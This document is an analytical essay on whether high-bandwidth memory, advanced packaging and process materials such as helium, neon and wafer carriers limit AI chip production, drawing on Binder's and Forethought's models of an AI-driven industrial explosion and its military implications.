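A shortage of packaging or high-bandwidth memory can limit the number of AI processors without limiting the number of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and of CoWoS, TSMC's main form of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

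The estimate combines company accounts with assumptions about chip sizes, prices and defect rates. It also accounts for the fab making the processor about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and for packaging taking place about 8 weeks before. The gap between 12% and 90% is so wide that errors in these assumptions probably don't change the conclusion.

But a high AI share of purchases does not prove that a component is scarce. AI processors are almost the only use for high-bandwidth memory, so AI companies would buy nearly all of it even during a glut. They can get more 3 nm wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they have almost no other buyers to outbid for high-bandwidth memory or CoWoS, so making more AI chips requires more supply of both.

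Packaging supply grew quickly. By the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, CoWoS capacity rose from 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered supply tight but easing. TSMC had little reason to add more packaging capacity than its 3 nm output could fill, and other companies could do some of the packaging.

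Spare 3 nm capacity was also disappearing. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take nearly 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting the processors and networking chips in AI servers. If TSMC switched to AI a quarter of the 3 nm wafers planned for phones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin processors, provided there was enough memory and packaging. Once TSMC has moved the available phone wafers to AI, AI companies will depend on new fabs for more.

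High-bandwidth memory is made in DRAM fabs, so its shortage is partly another cleanroom shortage. Each bit takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in sales of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's demand for high-bandwidth memory, measured in bits. If memory makers used the freed wafers for high-bandwidth memory, they would get only about a third as many bits, or 27% of the year's demand.

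### The evidence for a materials limit

The best evidence that materials also held back growth is that so many rose in price in 2026, including silicon wafers, hydrofluoric acid, helium, tungsten hexafluoride, gallium, ruthenium and glass cloth. Wars and export controls explain some of these increases, but demand from AI chips contributed to several.

Qnity, the electronic materials company that DuPont spun off in 2025, also warned of longer waits, as Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip complexity stretches electronic materials order windows to six months*. Wang calls the supply of such materials a key bottleneck for AI-related shipments. Longer order times can mean that plants are full, that customers are ordering early in case of a shortage, or that more complex materials take longer to make.

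Neither development shows that fabs lost output. By Patel's figures, the price of DRAM had roughly tripled, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to $12, so memory makers could easily absorb higher material costs and had no reason to cancel a fab because of them.

Wafer shipments, a more informative measure, rose 13.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Even if some of the extra wafers went into stock, the industry was very probably starting more wafers than before. Material shortages may have prevented faster growth, but if they had been the main obstacle, chipmakers would have had idle machines and little reason to press ASML for more.

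The shortage of wafer carriers is more directly relevant to new fabs. These carriers, called front-opening unified pods (FOUPs), are sealed plastic boxes that hold up to 25 wafers and protect them from dust as they move between machines. In *Rising material costs and FOUP shortages threaten semiconductor supply chains*, Liu (2026) interviewed Dennis Chen, a senior executive at the Taiwanese materials distributor Topco Scientific, who said that FOUPs were in short supply and that manufacturers were competing for stock as they expanded.

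A fab reuses its FOUPs for years but needs thousands of them to reach full output. A fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month and takes 14 to 20 weeks to finish each one has about 160,000 to 230,000 wafers in process. These fill 6,500 to 9,200 FOUPs, and the fab also needs spares.

Demand for FOUPs therefore rises sharply when fab construction speeds up. If chipmakers replace 10% of their FOUPs each year and capacity grows by 5%, they buy new FOUPs equal to 15% of the number in use. If growth doubles to 10%, they buy 20%, so FOUP makers need to produce a third more. There is no documented case of a fab opening late because it lacked FOUPs, and a new fab could start with fewer and add more as it ramps up. FOUPs are moulded plastic boxes, so making more of them should also be much easier than making more EUV machines, although they have to be very clean and fit the fab's handling equipment.

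### When a faster plant still arrives late

A gas plant usually takes less time to build and qualify than a fab, but the gas can still arrive late if the supplier starts late. If a fab takes 30 months and the gas plant 24, the supplier has to begin within six months of the fab's ground-breaking. If it waits until month 18, perhaps to see machines being installed before it spends money, the gas arrives a year late.

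Chipmakers give machine makers much more notice than this. In October 2026, ASML's customers were asking about machines for 2029 and 2030. If Qnity's customers order six months ahead, Qnity gets only a quarter of the notice it needs for a 24-month project. Suppliers can follow fab announcements and machine orders, but these don't commit anyone to buy from a particular plant.

Starting a year late may do little harm, because a new fab ramps up gradually and can draw on stocks. The table shows how much stock the industry would need, in months of use at the initial rate, if the supply of a material stopped growing while demand continued to rise. It assumes that supply and demand are equal at the start.

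| Years without supply growth | Stock needed if demand grows 6% a year | Stock needed if demand grows 14% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.7 months | 1.7 months |
| Two | 2.2 months | 5.3 months |
| Three | 4.5 months | 11 months |

Most chipmakers could get through one such year if they can store the material. Liquid helium is an exception at the higher growth rate, because it does not keep that long. Three years without growth in supply would exhaust most stocks if demand rose by 14% a year. Wafers are the clearest example, because new wafer plants take about three years.

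Qualification can lengthen the delay. A chipmaker that copies a proven process into a new fab will want the same materials from the same plants, because any change could lower the share of working chips. If those plants are at full capacity, it has to test a new source while the fab is ramping up, when engineers have many other possible causes of defects to investigate. Testing the new source in an existing fab first would avoid this, but only if the supplier's plant, or at least a pilot line, is finished in time.

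Material suppliers' fear of a glut is harder to overcome than the time it takes to build plants. Polysilicon makers, wafer makers and Nittobo have built capacity for booms that ended early or never came. Suppliers now hear that AI demand will last many years, often from companies that have not signed contracts with them. A chipmaker that orders EUV machines for 2028 could reduce suppliers' risk by signing long-term material contracts at the same time, as chipmakers did for wafers during the last shortage.

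## Whether materials would limit a build-out accelerated by AI

If AI and robots could do nearly all human work, the economy might double every year or two, and chip production might have to keep pace instead of growing by 7 to 15% a year. No one has established whether process materials would prevent this. The most detailed model of such growth groups materials into broad industries, so it cannot show a shortage of a single gas. Materials made from abundant ingredients could probably keep up if suppliers started building plants well ahead of demand. Supplies of helium and a few rare metals are less likely to keep up.

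### How fast an automated economy could grow

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. Today a company that builds more factories also has to find people to staff them. In a fully automated economy, factories could make the robots that staff them, so the only limit on growth would be how quickly factories, machines and mines could be used to build more factories, machines and mines. Binder assumes no other new technology.

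The calculation uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others. For each dollar of steel, for example, the tables give the value of the ore, coal and electricity that steelmakers used up. Binder adds government data on the buildings and machines that each industry needs and how fast they wear out.

If there were only one industry, its maximum growth rate would be

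g = (1 − a − d) / k

For each dollar of output, the industry uses up *a* dollars of its own product and spends *d* dollars replacing worn-out capital. It can invest the rest in new capital, and it needs *k* dollars of new capital for each extra dollar of annual output. With invented values of 0.4 for *a*, 0.1 for *d* and 1 for *k*, the industry can grow at a rate of 0.5 a year.

With many industries, the equation becomes

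x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. The tables *A*, *D* and *K* give the inputs used up, the capital replaced and the total capital needed per dollar of each industry's output. The equation holds when total output exactly covers all three uses and every industry grows at the same rate. Only one mix of industries satisfies it, and that mix gives the fastest growth the economy can sustain. This mix has far more heavy industry than the present American economy. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%.

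Binder then makes the model more realistic in several steps. The table shows the results at "emergency utilization", meaning that plants run day and night, as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance. The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.59 multiplies output by e^0.59, or about 1.8, in a year.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Increase in one year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
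| Labour is free | 0.85 | 134% | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace labour at a cost | 0.79 | 120% | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more capital | 0.70 | 101% | 1.0 |
| New capital takes time to build and install | 0.59 | 80% | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 38% | 2.2 |

At today's working hours, the rate of 0.59 falls to 0.45. Longer hours would do little for fabs, which already run around the clock.

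The delays in the model are short for chipmaking. Binder assumes an average of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average delay is about half the construction time because a builder commits materials gradually, so a fab that takes 28 to 32 months to reach volume production has an average delay of about 15 months. But longer delays do not stop the growth. With average delays of two years for all structures and six months for all equipment, and without the extra mining costs, the growth rate is 0.46 per year and the economy doubles in 1.5 years.

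These rates assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) also models the transition from today's economy, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. In its model, electricity generation, which is slow to expand because it needs so much capital, would double in about four years and again in another two. Most materials plants can be built and qualified in less than four years, so suppliers would have some time to respond before the fastest growth began.

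### Poorer ores

Rapid growth would force miners to use poorer deposits. Binder estimates the effect by assuming that the capital needed per tonne of metal is inversely proportional to the ore's metal content, because halving the content means processing twice as much rock for each tonne of metal.

Copper ore, for example, contained about 2% copper on average in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines requires about as much copper as people have mined in all of history. The table shows the estimated effect on new mines.

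| Size of economy | Copper in the ore | Mining capital per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.5% | 1.0× |
| 2× | 0.37% | 1.4× |
| 5× | 0.25% | 2.0× |
| 10× | 0.15% | 3.3× |

The extrapolation probably fails at around the last row, where the ore grade is close to 0.1% copper. Below about that grade, copper atoms mostly sit inside the crystals of ordinary minerals instead of forming grains that a mill can separate. Extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

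Binder expects that as ores get poorer, copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines will need two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and mines for iron and other ores about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year, which adds only about eight days to the doubling time. Copper, nickel, lead and zinc account for little of this slowdown. Even if their mines needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780 a year.

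Oil is a bigger problem, because an economy four times as large would nearly exhaust the reserves. Switching to solar power and batteries would reduce the growth rate to about 0.45. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Binder argued that scarce raw materials do not set a hard limit on growth.

This is persuasive for the economy as a whole. Mining makes up only about 1% of American output, so even large increases in its cost have little effect, much as a tenfold rise in the price of a rare gas barely changes the cost of a wafer. But a fab can still run short of a material that makes up little of its costs.

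### The objection about chips

One commenter on Binder's post suspected that leading-edge chip production would be the main bottleneck, because doubling it every year with current technology would be difficult. The commenter still thought fairly fast growth was likely.

Binder, writing as djbinder, answered that chips, though expensive, are a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that if chip factories take longer to build, the economy can start more of them. He added that he had not investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. The commenter replied that everything depends on whether huge spending can speed up a very complex industry with long lead times, and that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first.

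Binder's cost argument is sound, but it has less margin than it appears to. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs would not significantly affect growth, which understates the drop in his own results.

The amount of computing needed to replace each worker matters even more for the physical supply of chips. In Binder's model, a server with eight AI processors replaces about 130 workers and draws 12 kilowatts. Replacing all roughly 160 million American workers would take 1.2 million servers drawing about 15 gigawatts. The EUV machines now in use could support nearly 100 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

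Chips would therefore be plentiful at first. If the need for computing grew at 0.59 a year from that starting point while the number of EUV machines grew by 25% a year, as ASML's plans imply, the machines would become the limit after about six and a half years, between the fifth and sixth doubling. If each worker's replacement took ten times as much computing, the machines would become the limit within months. This rough calculation leaves out better chips, worn-out servers and the rest of the world, but it supports the commenter's guess about later doublings.

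The estimate of computing per worker is based on a comparison with the human brain, and its plausible values span four orders of magnitude. Binder accepts that growth could slow greatly if computing costs were 1,000 times higher, though he expects efficiency to improve quickly.

### What broad industries can hide

The model is even less suited to finding a shortage of one material. Input-output tables record dollars, and a dollar of oxygen counts the same as a dollar of neon if both belong to the industrial gas industry. A purifier of hydrofluoric acid counts as a chemical producer. The model also bases the capital needs of its 398 industries on about 70 broader ones, so it gives a fab the average for a wider group of electronics makers. The transition model has only 71 industries throughout.

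More detailed industry tables would not necessarily lower the growth estimate. Binder gets a rate of 0.54 for the United States with 45 industries and 0.61 with 398, before accounting for labour costs, because finer tables let the model avoid slow-growing branches of an industry. Finer tables also would not show a shortage of a particular gas, because the model assumes that any industry can produce more if it invests enough.

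Some materials discussed earlier do not work that way. The table shows how much fab output could grow on the present supply of each of five elements, assuming that fabs outbid all other users, recycle no more than they do now, and use the same amount per wafer. The helium figure assumes normal supply, before the loss of Qatar's output. The gold figure covers all electronics, and the germanium figure is what leading-edge fabs are estimated to need in 2028.

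| Element | Share of supply now used | Possible doublings | Years if output doubles every 1.2 years | Years if output grows 14% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 75% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Helium | 15% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 14 |
| Tungsten | 6.5% | 3.9 | 4.7 | 21 |
| Gold | 6% | 4.1 | 4.9 | 22 |
| Germanium | 0.5% | 7.7 | 9.3 | 41 |

At 14% annual growth, current production of most of these materials would meet fabs' demand for decades. If output doubles every 1.2 years, fabs would stop being small users within a few years. Recycling would provide a one-time gain. Recovering 90% of the helium, for example, would allow another 3.3 doublings, or four more years at the faster rate.

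Supply would also grow, and for some by-products it might grow very fast. An automated economy would need much more steel, and new steelworks with large oxygen plants could recover neon. Neon therefore probably has the best prospects for supply growth, although it has the least room in the table. Helium, by contrast, could become harder to supply. If the economy replaced natural gas with solar power, producers would lose the main business that pays for extracting helium, and they would have to drill for helium alone or pump gas that nobody wanted to burn. Moving away from coal could similarly remove the largest potential source of extra germanium.

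Binder recognises this kind of problem, noting that cobalt output depends on copper and nickel mining and that rare earth elements occur together in fixed ratios. Magnet makers, for example, need dysprosium, which is a small part of the mixture. Binder proposes mining enough of the mixture to get the dysprosium and storing or discarding the rest, even if that means processing 50 to 100 times as much material as the magnet makers want.

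Chipmakers could afford to do the same with ruthenium, which makes up 7% of the platinum-group metal mined. Binder estimates that mining these metals would need seven times as much capital per tonne in an economy ten times as large. If the price of ruthenium also rose sevenfold from its March 2026 level, half a gram per wafer would cost about $200. That is 2% of the per-wafer cost of building a leading-edge fab, if that cost is spread over five years of output. Time is a greater difficulty than cost, because a deep platinum shaft now takes six to eight years to build, and demand that doubles every 1.2 years grows at least 32-fold in that time. Robots might dig faster, but how much faster is unknown.

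Purified chemicals have fewer physical limits, because producers can get more fluorspar and quartz, but suppliers would have to build plants before the demand existed. At a growth rate of 0.59, fabs would need 3.3 times as much of a material by the time a two-year plant project finished, so suppliers would have to commit to adding more than twice their existing capacity. At 14% a year, fabs would need 1.3 times as much.

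A planner who knew future demand, like the one in Binder's transition model, would order those plants early, at little cost to the economy. Real suppliers may wait, as polysilicon makers did, unless they have long-term contracts or government guarantees. If they wait, materials could slow growth even though producing enough was physically possible and cheap.

In later work on how quickly an energy system could reproduce itself, Binder acknowledged that complex products such as robots and silicon chips need much longer supply chains than energy and bulk metals, and could plausibly be harder to expand. He found their limits harder to calculate from basic physics.

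### The exchange about gold

Another commenter asked Binder whether he had considered gold and silver. The commenter roughly estimated that extracting current world production of these metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. They expected users to economise as prices rose, but pointed out that electronics needs gold.

The estimate is plausible. Ordinary rock contains about 0.004 grams of gold per tonne, while ore contains about 3.5 grams. By Binder's rule, ordinary rock would take nearly 900 times as much capital per gram of gold, and the true cost could be higher because the gold is harder to separate. Binder's model would not show this increase because it groups gold and silver with iron ore, which is abundant.

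But chipmakers would not need common rock for a long time. Most of the gold that people buy each year goes into jewellery, bars and coins. Those buyers could stop buying gold, or sell some of what they hold, without closing a factory. Gold is an example of a scarcity that the model misses but that would probably not limit chip production for at least the first four doublings.

### Whether past growth is a guide

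Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), reach a similar growth rate by a simpler method. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years. They think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, while construction delays would lengthen it. Their overall estimate, in what they call a rough research note, is a doubling time of about a year.

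They guess that raw materials will not be a bottleneck, because in the past people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently or improved mining. Davidson defended this view in a later exchange, arguing that societies have spent only a minority of their income on obtaining raw materials for at least the last few centuries. He added that faster growth would come from more labour and capital, some of which could go into finding and extracting more materials. He therefore thought sceptics should explain why a bottleneck would appear now when it never did before.

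A commenter answered that the evidence covers only a limited range. The economy has grown perhaps 10,000- to 100,000-fold over the past 10,000 years, so it would be surprising to hit a resource limit within the next tenfold increase, but not within the next thousandfold. Davidson agreed that raw materials are harder to replace than in simple economic models, though he still expected people to be able to buy more of them.

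Davidson's argument is stronger for the whole economy than for one industry. World output kept growing while the polysilicon shortage slowed solar installations, so steady economic growth does not show that every industry got its materials. Past growth rates are also a weak guide, because no past mining company had unlimited robot labour. In the data that Kavlak and colleagues collected, no metal's output grew faster than 14.7% a year over an 18-year period, so the 80% a year in Binder's model would be unprecedented.

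Davidson and Hadshar caution that if one type of physical capital becomes cheaper more slowly than the rest, and nothing can replace it, it could hold back growth as a whole. Gas purification plants might be an example, though nobody has measured how quickly their costs fall as production grows.

### A fab engineer's much lower estimate

An engineer who builds AI systems at a Samsung fab in the United States expects far less acceleration. Even if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available, the engineer estimates that total chip capacity would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 7%. Leading-edge capacity would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year, instead of 14%.

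Several physical limits explain the small difference:

- ASML makes about 65 EUV machines a year, and its suppliers need time to expand. Assembling a machine and installing it in a fab takes seven to nine months.
- A new process takes one to two years of trial production to reach an acceptable share of working chips. AI could analyse the defects much faster, but each trial wafer still spends months in the fab.
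- Construction includes steps that planning cannot shorten much, such as letting concrete harden for about a month and running equipment long enough to find slow failures.

Robots would add little inside the fab, because specialised machines already move and process the wafers. People mostly do repairs, and technicians can learn entry-level work in two or three months.

The supply of process materials is not prominent on this list. The engineer mentions contamination and variation in materials as causes of defects but doesn't mention shortages. That fits the record of recent shortages. But it is weak evidence about whether materials would limit much faster growth, because other limits keep growth below 20% a year throughout the estimate. At 18.2% growth, fabs would need 1.4 times as much of a material after two years, only slightly more than the 1.3 times needed at 14%.

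The engineer calls the 20 to 30% acceleration a guess. It may be too low even for the near term, since ASML already plans to raise EUV output by about 30% in 2027 without such AI. The argument about trial production is more convincing, and it also applies to qualification. A change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, and a single trial takes 14 to 20 weeks, about a quarter to a third of the time Binder's economy takes to double.

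AI might still relieve some shortages quickly by finding ways to use less of a material, as Cymer's software did for neon in 2015. Once a recipe change passes its tests, other fabs can adopt it without waiting for a new gas plant.

The two forecasts conflict less than they appear to. Binder's highest rates apply after the economy has spent several years changing its mix of industries, while the engineer considers the next two to three years with roughly today's suppliers. Both forecasts are consistent with slow growth at first and much faster growth later. The main disagreement is over whether robots could eventually build more ASML plants, optics workshops and gas purifiers as readily as other factories. The engineer concentrates on robots inside fabs, so the estimate does not answer this question.

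It is also uncertain whether any of this will happen. Introducing a repost of Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Vasco Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show that rapid growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

### Why the growth rate matters to military power

Binder argues that military power still depends on industrial capacity. An automated economy could make far more drones and artillery shells than its rivals, and would need few workers or soldiers. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as a rival that started from the same size, compared with only 1.3 times as much if output grows 14% a year. Binder expects this competition to make restraint difficult, because a country that refused to automate would soon fall behind one that automated.

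Davidson and Hadshar also think the leading country could quickly gain a decisive military advantage. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might be better placed to expand industry. Such a government could fall behind its rivals in developing AGI but still overtake them in building factories.

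Which countries benefit depends partly on which parts of the economy grow fastest. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that growth driven by better AI software and chips would favour the United States and its partners in the chip supply chain, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Broad industrial growth would give a larger role to China and the Gulf states, which have strong industrial bases and more permissive regulation.

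Faster growth would also make export controls on materials more powerful. If a shortage of one gas stopped a country's chip production from growing for a year, the country would end the year 12% behind a rival growing at 14%, or 45% behind a rival growing at Binder's rate of 0.59. China already controls most of the world's gallium supply, and Japan controls nearly all of the world's EUV photoresist supply. Governments that expected such rapid growth would have a much stronger reason to build stockpiles and spare plants.
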